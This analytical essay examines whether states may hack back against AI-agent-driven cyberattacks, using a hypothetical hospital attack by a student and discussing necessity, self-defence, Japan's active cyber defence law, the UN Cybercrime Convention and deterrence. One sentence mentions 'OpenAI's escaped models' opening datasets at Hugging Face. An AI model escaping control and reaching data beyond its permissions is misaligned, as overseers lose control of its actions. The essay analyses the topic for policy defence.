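None of the conditions for necessity depends on who caused the danger. A state can therefore plead necessity when it responds to a private attacker, or when its response infringes the rights of a state that has done nothing wrong.

This makes the plea attractive and easy to abuse. Britain warned the International Law Commission in 1998 that the abuse could be very serious. The International Court of Justice has read the conditions strictly. The best-known example is the *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* case, which arose after Hungary stopped work on dams on the Danube in 1989 because it feared for the environment and Budapest's drinking water.

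The Court accepted in 1997 that these were essential interests, but it rejected the plea. Hungary had not proved the danger was certain enough in 1989, and the Court said an imminent peril must be much more than a possible one. Hungary also had other options, such as purifying the river water, and their higher cost did not matter. Hungary had also helped create the situation, since it had agreed to speed up the works only months before it stopped them.

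Eight governments have nevertheless accepted that necessity can apply to cyber operations. Cyber Law Toolkit's *Plea of necessity* collects the published positions of the Czech Republic, France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland. Germany considers protecting citizens from serious physical harm an essential interest, even if the attack does not hit critical infrastructure. It would also let a state act before it knows who is behind the attack. The Netherlands says the damage need not be physical but must be more than an inconvenience. Norway mentions an attack that runs through equipment in a third country, which is the case that concerns the adviser. Sweden expects the plea to succeed only rarely.

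### "Only" means only

Most pleas of necessity fail because the state had another option. James Crawford, who led the Commission's final work on the Articles, wrote that "only" in Article 25 means "only". In *The Plea of Necessity in Cyber Emergencies* (2023), Henning Lahmann, a legal scholar at Leiden University, works out what this requires of a state under cyberattack. The state must first use every defence inside its own network that could work, such as disconnecting machines, fixing flaws and restoring backups, even if these cost more. It should normally also notify the state where the attacking server is located, unless there are strong signs that this would be useless or make things worse.

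Some scholars consider the "only way" test impossible to meet. Tribunals that judged Argentina's response to its economic crisis around 2001 could always think of another policy, partly because they knew how events had turned out. Lahmann thinks this criticism matters less for cyberattacks, which usually have one identifiable source and few possible remedies, but he accepts the point about hindsight. He suggests giving the benefit of the doubt to a state that followed an emergency plan that moves step by step from mild to intrusive measures.

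AI agents make it less safe to assume that an attack has a single source. An attacker can keep copies of the agents ready on other servers, so disabling one machine may gain only minutes. The victim state would have to show that its intrusion could have protected the hospitals, since an ineffective act does not count as a way to safeguard them.

A state could also lose the plea if it contributed to the emergency. The Tallinn experts thought that a state could still invoke the plea if it had merely failed to protect its own networks. Lahmann disagrees, at least where a government has been completely negligent and this led to the emergency. The Commission requires a contribution to be substantial, so a government should not lose the plea because a hospital installed a software update a week late. A government that let its hospitals run without updates or backups for years would be in a weaker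 position.

A successful plea of necessity does not settle whether the acting state must pay for the damage, so the owner of a wrongly disabled server may still have a claim. Lahmann argues that necessity can never excuse a use of force, though some scholars disagree. If the attackers had routed their commands through another hospital's server, destroying that server could injure patients there, and the plea might then not cover the operation at all.

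A state that lacks the code to disable a server might be able to borrow it from an ally. Lahmann finds the text of the Articles favourable to this, because helping with an act that is not wrongful is not wrongful either. Others argue that necessity excuses only the state in danger, so an ally that helps could still be acting wrongfully. In either case, the ally could carry out the operation itself only if it was also in danger.

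### When the emergency becomes routine

On 18 March 1967 the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker carrying more than 100,000 tons of oil, ran aground off Cornwall. After other measures failed, Britain bombed the ship to burn the oil before it reached the coast. Lawyers often cite the bombing as a model case of necessity. Governments expected more tanker wrecks, so in 1969 they adopted a convention that set out when a coastal state may intervene.

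Lahmann's 2020 article proposes the same step for cyberattacks. He argues that the plea of necessity is meant for rare and unforeseen events, but serious cyberattacks that nobody can attribute in time are neither rare nor unforeseen. States that kept relying on the plea would turn the exception into the rule and make the law less predictable. His book *Unilateral Remedies to Cyber Operations* also concludes, in the chapter *Transnational Cybersecurity, Unilateral Remedies, and the Rule of Law*, that necessity cannot be a stable legal basis for incidents that recur often.

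He made this argument before AI agents could run attacks, and it is stronger now, as some invented figures show. Suppose a country suffers 1,000 serious attacks a year, ten of which threaten an essential interest, and that it cannot stop the damage from one of those ten by acting at home. It could then plead necessity once a year to justify an intrusion abroad. If AI multiplied the attacks by ten and nothing else changed, it could do so almost monthly. Even if every plea were sound, fifty such countries would make 500 intrusions a year, more than one a day, mostly into the few states that host many of the world's rented servers.

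Article 25 does not require an emergency to be unforeseen, which weakens part of Lahmann's argument. But repeated attacks can still weaken a plea of necessity, because a government that has not prepared for a kind of attack it has already seen several times looks increasingly like one that contributed to the emergency.

Japan will be an early test. Since 1 October 2026, its police and Self-Defense Forces may break into attacking servers and disable them before damage occurs, according to TV Asahi's *「能動的サイバー防御」きょう開始 警察や自衛隊 攻撃サーバー侵入し無害化措置* (2026). A senior government figure compared the power to the ability to strike enemy bases. Acting before any damage is hard to reconcile with the Commission's view that a state must establish a peril objectively, not merely fear it.

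The first request to use Japan's new powers came within weeks. Stan (2026), in *GMO asks Japan for active cyber defence after hack*, reports that hackers broke into a service run by the internet company GMO, which rents servers to currency traders. They demanded money and threatened to place unauthorised orders through accounts at more than 70 brokers. On 24 October GMO asked the government to trace, block and neutralise the attackers' systems, and said this would be the first use of the powers. GMO is not one of the critical infrastructure operators that the law designates. If the attackers' servers are abroad, Japan will need the host state's consent, an argument that disabling them does not violate sovereignty, or a plea of necessity. Fraudulent trades are serious for customers, but they would support a much weaker plea than hospital closures would. Companies will keep asking for such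 help, and ministers will find it hard to refuse them all.

The treaty Lahmann has in mind would require a state to warn the server's operator and the government of the country where the server is located before acting, except in extreme urgency. An independent body would review the operation afterwards, and a state that had hit the wrong machine would pay compensation. Governments that want to hack back have a reason to keep software flaws secret, but criminals may find the same flaws, and AI has made that more likely. The treaty would therefore normally require states to report the flaws they find.

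Lahmann concedes that such a treaty might make hacking back more common. That risk seems acceptable if governments are going to hack back anyway, and Japan's law suggests that they are. It is less clear who would negotiate the treaty, since the UN's Global Mechanism works by consensus.

### Self-defence against a private attacker

Self-defence would allow a state to do much more than disable a server, including using military force. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". In the *Nicaragua* case the International Court of Justice held that only the gravest uses of force are armed attacks, judged by their "scale and effects". According to Cyber Law Toolkit's *Self defence*, a cyber operation that killed or seriously injured a number of people, or caused significant damage to property, would clearly qualify. The United States is nearly alone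 in arguing that any unlawful use of force is an armed attack. Ireland thinks a cyber operation could be an armed attack only in exceptional circumstances, though it would count one that caused a loss of functionality without physical damage if the effects were comparable to those of a conventional attack.

Almost none of the known AI-enabled intrusions come near this. The criminals and spies in Anthropic's reports stole data and extorted money, and OpenAI's escaped models opened five datasets at Hugging Face. Closing a country's hospitals for four days is much worse, and if patients died as a direct result, the victim state would have a serious argument. Proving that the attack caused the deaths could be difficult. In September 2020 a ransomware attack closed the emergency department of a hospital in Düsseldorf, and a woman died after her ambulance had to go to another city. Prosecutors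 investigated the attackers for negligent homicide but could not show that the delay had caused her death.

The victim state would also have to show that a private person can commit an armed attack. Article 51 does not specify who the attacker must be, and the Security Council referred to the right of self-defence after terrorists attacked the United States on 11 September 2001. In 2004, however, the Court described the right as applying to an attack by one state against another. A year later, in a case between the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda, it declined to decide whether a state may defend itself against large-scale attacks by irregular forces.

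Governments that believe a state may use force against private attackers abroad still have to justify doing so in a country that did not attack them. Some rely on the "unwilling or unable" doctrine, which allows force if the government there will not or cannot stop the attackers. The United States gave this reason to the UN in 2014 for bombing the Islamic State group in Syria, and Canada, Australia and Turkey used similar language in 2015. Supporters say that no state should have to endure attacks because its neighbour has lost control of its territory. Critics, including Brazil and Mexico, object that the UN Charter contains no such exception, and that in practice the attacked state decides for itself whether another government has tried hard enough, which favours strong states over weak ones. Lahmann considers the doctrine's status in customary law unclear.

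AI gives critics of the "unwilling or unable" doctrine another argument. No government can stop a three-hour attack by an unknown resident, so in that sense every government is "unable", including those that support the doctrine. If that kind of inability were enough, one student's attack could make almost any country a lawful target. Supporters would have to limit the doctrine to governments that cannot act even after being told whom to look for.

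### The hospital attack as it happens

Suppose the victim state's investigators find the rented server's address in the second hour, while the agents are still locking the systems of one hospital after another and half the hospitals are working normally.

The victim state should immediately telephone the cloud company and the authorities of the state where the server is located. Parties to the Budapest Convention must keep a contact point available day and night, and a company that answers can disconnect the server in minutes. Meanwhile, the hospitals under attack should cut their own outside connections. This may stop the attack, in which case the victim state has no need to hack anything and therefore no right to do so under Article 25 of the Articles on State Responsibility. Under that rule, a state is expected to accept the inconvenience of its hospitals working on paper for a day.

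The victim state could, however, plausibly plead necessity if nobody abroad answers its calls and the hospitals cannot safely disconnect, for example because ambulance dispatch and intensive care depend on the same network. Patients' lives are an essential interest, the peril is more than a possibility, and the compute state has little at stake in one small server that a new customer has just rented. This holds only if the victim state's own neglect did not substantially help the attackers get in. The victim state does not have to know whether a student or a foreign army is responsible.

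The responding state should choose the mildest method that works, which probably means blocking the server's traffic and leaving its disk alone. The disk may hold the keys that would unlock the hospitals' files, so destroying it could harm the patients the operation is meant to protect.

Self-defence would add nothing useful. The cyberattack probably does not qualify as an armed attack, and even if it did, the victim state could lawfully do only what was necessary to stop it.

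### A week later

By the seventh day the hospitals have reopened, and the victim state can no longer plead necessity in most cases. Lahmann notes that a peril is usually no longer imminent once an operation is complete. The peril continues if technicians find a hidden program in the hospital network that still takes orders from the server, although removing the program would normally be less intrusive than acting against the server. Lahmann would also allow a state to go after stolen secrets that still threaten an essential interest. The student may have taken patient records, but copies are easy to make, so deleting one set from a foreign server would protect few patients.

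The victim state can no longer act in self-defence. The attack is over, so military action would be retaliation, and the origin state has shown that it is willing and able to investigate.

Consent is now the most useful route, though it may have come too slowly to help in the second hour. The other three governments can take the steps the adviser's letters asked for. If the stolen key came from a criminal marketplace, the four governments can also start planning a takedown, which may take a year.

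## Deterring individuals and the states that shelter them

The adviser's tenth question is what would deter the next student and any state inclined to shelter one. Ministers now know which responses are lawful, but whether those would deter anyone depends on who the attackers are and what they expect to happen to them.

### The deterrence calculation

In the simplest model, a threat deters an attacker when the chance of punishment multiplied by its severity exceeds the gain from the attack. Suppose closing the hospitals is worth 10 to the student, in excitement or reputation, and a conviction would be a loss of 100. If the student expects a 20% chance of conviction, the expected loss is 20 and the attack is not worth it. At 5%, the expected loss is 5 and the student goes ahead. The threat deters the student only if the expected chance of conviction is above 10%.

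A government could also leave the chance at 5% and raise the penalty above 200. The model treats the two approaches as equivalent, but criminologists have generally found that people respond more to the likelihood of getting caught than to the length of the sentence. Deterrence depends on how likely the attacker thinks getting caught is. Investigators found the student within days, but a student who had expected to stay anonymous would have felt no threat.

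### Twenty attackers in twenty thousand

A government also has to think about everyone else who could attack. If 20,000 people can shut down a hospital network and threats deter 99.9% of them, 20 still attack.

| Able to attack (invented figures) | Deterred | Expected number who attack |
|---|---|---|
| 20 governments | 99.9% | 0.02 |
| 20,000 people | 99.9% | 20 |
| 200,000 people | 99.9% | 200 |
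| 200,000 people | 99.99% | 20 |

Most of the 20,000 don't want to harm a hospital, so 99.9% may be a realistic figure. But if AI gives ten times as many people this ability, threats have to fail one-tenth as often to keep the number of attackers the same.

Imperfect threats could restrain a few governments because those governments could watch each other, negotiate, and learn from each crisis what the other side would not accept. A government can do none of this with 20 strangers who become known only after they attack. Those 20 are also the people the threat deterred least, so a harsher threat would probably stop few of them.

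Some attackers care more about their cause than the penalty. If an activist values an attack at 1,000, a penalty of 100 is too small to deter them even if it is certain, and a public trial may add to what they gain. Very young attackers may hardly think about penalties. In 2022 a British teenager on bail for hacking broke into the games company Rockstar from a hotel room, using a phone and a streaming stick plugged into the television, because the police had taken his laptop. Other attackers live in countries that will neither prosecute them nor hand them over, so they run almost no risk of punishment until they travel.

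### What arrests and sanctions have achieved

Some of the best evidence on punishment concerns hackers who work for or alongside Russia. *Holding state-sponsored hackers and other cyber proxies to account* (Hakmeh, Moynihan and Prakash, Chatham House, 2026) examines what Ukraine and its allies did about these hackers, mainly between 2022 and 2024.

Their clearest success is Operation Cronos. In February 2024 authorities from at least ten countries seized the servers of LockBit, a gang that supplied ransomware to other criminals, known as affiliates. They also arrested some affiliates, froze cryptocurrency and exposed the gang's internal data. LockBit was soon back online, but its affiliates no longer trusted it, its activity fell sharply, and it has barely recovered. Some people took its quick return as proof that the operation had failed, but Hakmeh and colleagues conclude that the operation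 deterred the activity without eliminating the gang.

LockBit was vulnerable because it depended on trust between criminals. A student with AI agents has no affiliates; the agents do much of the work accomplices used to do, and police cannot frighten agents or turn them into informers.

Police have also had some effect on volunteers. NoName057(16) is a pro-Russian group that floods websites with traffic, and American prosecutors attribute more than 1,500 attacks to it between March 2022 and June 2025. An international operation took down more than 100 servers, Germany and Spain issued arrest warrants for seven suspects, and the authorities warned supporters that they risked prosecution. Officials believed that some of the less committed volunteers then dropped out, though nobody has verified how many. Pro-Russian groups have continued to flood websites in NATO countries.

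Extradition can reach people who thought they were safe. A third country handed Victoria Dubranova, a Ukrainian, over to the United States, where prosecutors accuse her of taking part in NoName057(16) and in another group that damaged the controls of drinking-water systems. She has pleaded not guilty, and her case was ongoing in March 2026. South Korea and Italy have extradited Russians in connection with the Phobos ransomware. But another Russian, whom the United States charged in 2024 with helping Russian military intelligence attack Ukrainian government computers, remains at large, and Russia's constitution forbids extraditing its citizens. An indictment still makes foreign travel dangerous for people like him, but that matters little to those who never planned to leave Russia.

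Prosecution remains slow and expensive, and Hakmeh and colleagues found relatively few successful cases. In the model's terms, most attackers probably still face a chance of punishment closer to 5% than 20%.

Sanctions on named people freeze their assets and restrict their travel. Britain, for example, listed 18 officers of Russian military intelligence in July 2025. The people listed often own little in the West, so the main value of such lists may be to signal which conduct governments will not accept. Sanctions might matter more to a 20-year-old student, who owns even less but could lose the chance to study or work in much of the world. They would deter only students who had considered that risk beforehand.

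Public attribution has a weaker record. The Stimson Center reports that more governments, including China, Iran and Singapore, now accuse others publicly, but that the accused do not appear to have changed their behaviour much. Hurel and Mott suggest that accusations may lose their effect when governments repeat them often, and that shaming can embolden an adversary. An activist who wants attention might also welcome being publicly accused.

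Hakmeh and colleagues found no public evidence that these measures together had changed Russia's reliance on proxies. Individuals may have responded more than the Russian government did, but nobody can count the people who decided not to attack after reading about an arrest.

### The UN Convention against Cybercrime

Most of these measures depend on evidence and suspects in other countries. The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, should make both easier to obtain. By 4 December 2026, 96 countries had signed it but only three had ratified it, according to *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026). The third was Vietnam, in April, according to Viet Nam News' *Viet Nam deposits instrument of ratification for UN convention against cybercrime*. The Record reported that the treaty takes effect 90 days after the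 fortieth ratification. The United States has not signed it.

Once in force, the United Nations treaty will require its members to have powers to preserve stored data quickly, order companies to produce it, and disclose enough traffic data to trace a connection. Members will also have to help one another collect electronic evidence of serious crimes, defined as those with a maximum sentence of at least four years. The treaty also sets up a 24-hour cooperation network, according to CADE's *UN Convention against Cybercrime opens for signature in Hanoi*. In the hospital case, these duties would cover the rented server's login records, the AI company's logs and the name behind the student's internet address. The adviser cannot rely on them yet, and at the first year's pace, forty ratifications would take more than a decade.

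The treaty would also let a determined state keep sheltering a suspect. If a member refuses to extradite a suspect only because the suspect is its own citizen, it must submit the case to its own prosecutors when the other state asks. Those prosecutors can still decide that the evidence is weak. A victim state might then take the dispute to the International Court of Justice, but Qatar and Vietnam have refused to be bound by the clause that allows this, according to the Dutch treaty database Verdragenbank. Russia, which initiated the treaty, planned to submit it for ratification by the end of 2026, with reservations, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*.

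Governments are already discussing a supplementary protocol to the untested treaty. Anjum and Abdalla (2026) describe the proposals in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* China's would make it a crime to intentionally spread false information using AI. It could also make providers of technical support, possibly including AI companies, liable if they should have known that criminals were using their services. Russia's covers criminal use of AI, extremism and public disorder. The EU, Norway, Britain and New Zealand want evidence of a gap in the law before they add offences.

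On hacking, the governments that are cautious about new offences have the better argument. The treaty's wording is technology-neutral, so a student who deliberately breaks into a hospital commits the same offence with or without AI agents. Ratification by more countries would help hospitals more than new offences would. Broad offences could also discourage ratification by governments that fear having to help prosecute another government's political opponents.

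### Pressure on states that shelter attackers

When prosecutors cannot reach a hacker, governments can put pressure on the state that protects the hacker. A state is easier to deter because it is easy to find. Suppose protecting the hacker is worth 10 to a government, and the hacking is worth 10 to the hacker. If the government is 90% sure that other states will respond, a penalty of 12 is enough to change its mind. A hacker who expects a 5% chance of conviction could ignore any penalty below 200. Losing a visa agreement might therefore influence a government even when the prospect of prison does not influence the hacker.

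Sheltered attackers may also do a disproportionate share of the harm. In a hypothetical group of 20 attackers, 16 live in countries that cooperate, and the police catch each of them after two attacks. The other four are sheltered and attack ten times each in the same year, so they are responsible for 40 of the 72 attacks.

Hakmeh and colleagues want governments to distinguish states that lack the means to act against attackers from those that shelter them deliberately. The first group needs training and equipment. For the second, they suggest learning from the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that publicly lists countries with weak controls on financial crime. A similar list of states that ignore notices about hackers would not require proof that a state had ordered an attack. Hakmeh and colleagues also want the United States, Britain, the EU, Australia, Canada and Japan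 to prepare sanctions in advance against the hosting companies and cryptocurrency exchanges that proxies use, so that these businesses cannot avoid them by moving to another country.

Russia is the hardest case for this approach. Hakmeh and colleagues see no sign that its government investigates the large amount of cybercrime originating there, and they infer that it still gains more from proxies than it loses. Countries have already imposed many sanctions on Russia over its war in Ukraine, so another one probably adds little. Pressure should work better on a government that wants something from the countries applying it.

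Those countries also have to be willing to act. The Stimson Center found that governments often decide a cyberattack is not worth responding to, given their other interests. Hurel and Mott contrast Albania, which cut diplomatic ties with Iran over a cyberattack, with Costa Rica, which declared a state of emergency after a ransomware attack by the Conti gang but never officially linked the gang to Russia. A government that expects most victims to respond as Costa Rica did has less reason to give up the hackers it shelters.

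### Denial and the cost of failure

Denial works against any attacker if the repair comes before the attack. In the BeyondTrust case, attackers were exploiting a newly published flaw within four days. At that speed, a hospital that takes 30 days to install a fix is exposed for 26 days, while one that takes three days is protected before the attacks begin. But hospitals have reasons to be slow, since a faulty update to a ventilator or scanner can hurt patients. Patching also can't stop attacks that use a zero-day, because no fix exists yet.

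AI companies can cut off attackers by banning their accounts. A ban in the first hour of the student's break-in might have saved most of the hospitals. A later ban barely hinders a thief who has other stolen keys. Bans would deter more if companies also gave the police their logs, because that would raise the chance of conviction. But sharing logs would produce the same kind of false alarms as reports from cloud companies.

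Companies can also give defenders their strongest models first, as Anthropic has done by limiting Mythos to trusted partners. The value of this head start depends on how many flaws defenders fix before attackers get a comparable model. Suppose a model finds 200 serious flaws in hospital software, the software's makers fix 150, and hospitals install 100 of those fixes. Half the flaws are still open when attackers get a comparable model. It makes sense to give software makers access first, because their fixes can protect hospitals everywhere, including in countries whose experts cannot use the model.

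It is harder to say whether AI helps defenders enough to offset what attackers gain. In October 2025 the Stimson Center called AI's net effect on attack and defence unclear, and noted that better defensive tools had not significantly reduced the number of threats. The 2026 cases show what attackers have gained since, but they are a biased sample, because attacks that AI helped to prevent are seldom reported.

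The war in Ukraine is a useful test of what defence can achieve without deterrence. Russia has attacked Ukrainian networks constantly, and in 2023 hackers temporarily disabled the country's largest telephone company, but the government still functions and the army still communicates. Hakmeh and colleagues credit the defences that Ukraine has built since 2014 and extensive help from Western governments and companies. These greatly reduced the harm but did not persuade Russia to stop. Hospitals in most countries have no such help. AI may well improve defence enough for a large bank or software maker, which has people to act on the flaws it finds, but probably not yet for a hospital where two technicians look after everything.

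Denial protects targets, but it deters attackers only if they lose something when an attack fails. The Stimson Center argues that they rarely do. A hacker whose attack fails loses a tool at most and learns something about the defences, whereas an army that fails to take a town loses soldiers. Microsoft reportedly blocks 600 million attacks on its customers a day, so failure evidently does not deter every attacker.

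In the model, better defences deter more when failed attacks are also punished. Suppose they cut the student's chance of success to 40%, so that the expected gain falls from 10 to 4. If every attempt carries a 5% chance of conviction, the expected penalty is 5 and the student gives up. If the police pursue only successful attacks, the expected penalty falls to 2 and the attack is still worthwhile. AI agents make it easy to try again, so better defences could deter considerably more if hospitals reported failed break-ins and police followed up the reports.

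### Consequences, integration or constant disruption

Strategists who know this record still disagree about what to do. The Stimson Center wants governments to say which acts they will punish and then follow through with sanctions, prosecutions and lawful countermeasures. It considers the main obstacle political, because governments keep their thresholds vague to preserve their freedom of action, and attackers test those thresholds until somebody reacts. It warns that a strategy to deter everything will almost certainly fail.

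Clear thresholds are useful against a foreign military command, whose lawyers will read them, but the next student to mount an attack will not read them. The paper points out that governments first used deterrence in law enforcement, where it takes continuous effort that never ends. That idea becomes more useful than published thresholds as more individuals become able to attack. People consulted for the paper noted that the most severe attacks remain rare, perhaps because attackers expect serious consequences. If that is the reason, this restraint may not last, because until recently few people outside governments could have carried out such attacks.

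Hurel and Mott, writing for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, propose campaigns that combine cyber operations with other kinds of pressure and that governments adjust by trial and error. Before choosing a response, officials would ask how the adversary will see it, whether it will come in time, and what else it might damage. Nobody can design a campaign for an attacker with no history, so this approach is much less useful against first-time attackers than against known groups and states that shelter hackers.

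They also suggest considering when "big sticks" or covert action might be justified, even against attacks that fall short of armed conflict. They mention an American official who raised the possibility of using lethal force against people in the commercial hacking industry. Threatening to kill a student in a friendly country would be unlawful, and few students would believe the threat.

Microsoft funded both the Stimson and RUSI projects. It has an interest in governments doing more to stop attacks on its products, though that does not make either argument wrong.

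Others argue that threats have never worked well in cyberspace, where adversaries are always in contact, and that a government should keep disrupting them instead of waiting to retaliate. American strategists call this persistent engagement, and the US Defense Department adopted it in 2018. Emily Goldman, a senior American cyber strategist, told a NATO conference in May 2025 that the aim was to constrain opponents' options before they act. Supporters accept that conventional threats still deter cyberattacks as destructive as an armed attack.

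Because constant disruption does not depend on fear, it has an advantage against people who ignore penalties. But it needs an adversary with networks to disrupt, and the student had little to disrupt before renting a server for the attack. To find the next student in advance, a government would have to search the computers of thousands of innocent people in friendly countries, and it might need a legal excuse for each intrusion. Other governments could also mistake the searches for preparations for an attack, a danger the Stimson Center describes.

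Disruption is more practical against the services attackers share, such as markets for stolen keys and hosting companies that ignore complaints. Hakmeh and colleagues recommend long campaigns against such suppliers, because proxies recover quickly from single takedowns. The case for this grows stronger as capability spreads, since a government cannot watch 20,000 people but many of them may buy from the same few sellers.

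### The next student and the origin state

The victim state should press for a trial in the origin state, whose police can seize the student's computers. That would probably be quicker than arguing over extradition. The verdict should reach people of the student's age, along with the fact that the AI company's logs led to the culprit, since many may assume that a stolen key makes them anonymous. If the publicity raises their expected chance of conviction from 5% to 15%, an attack worth 10 to them is no longer worthwhile. Some will instead learn to hide their connections better or run an open-weight model at home.

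Ministers can also use incentives, which the Stimson Center counts as part of deterrence. If the health ministry authorized and paid people to find flaws in its systems, a curious student could earn money and a reputation lawfully. This might influence people who never think about prison.

The origin state has been willing to investigate, so there is nothing to punish it for. Ministers should thank it publicly, because other governments will notice that cooperation settled the matter. If it had ignored the notice, they could have started with visa restrictions and kept countermeasures in reserve. A government that gained little from protecting the student would probably give way to modest pressure. A government whose military had hired the student would have more to lose by cooperating, and the victim state would need allies to apply enough pressure.

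The next attacker may be an activist who doesn't care about prison and lives in a country that ignores every diplomatic request. Ministers with a limited budget should therefore fund faster repairs and good backups first.
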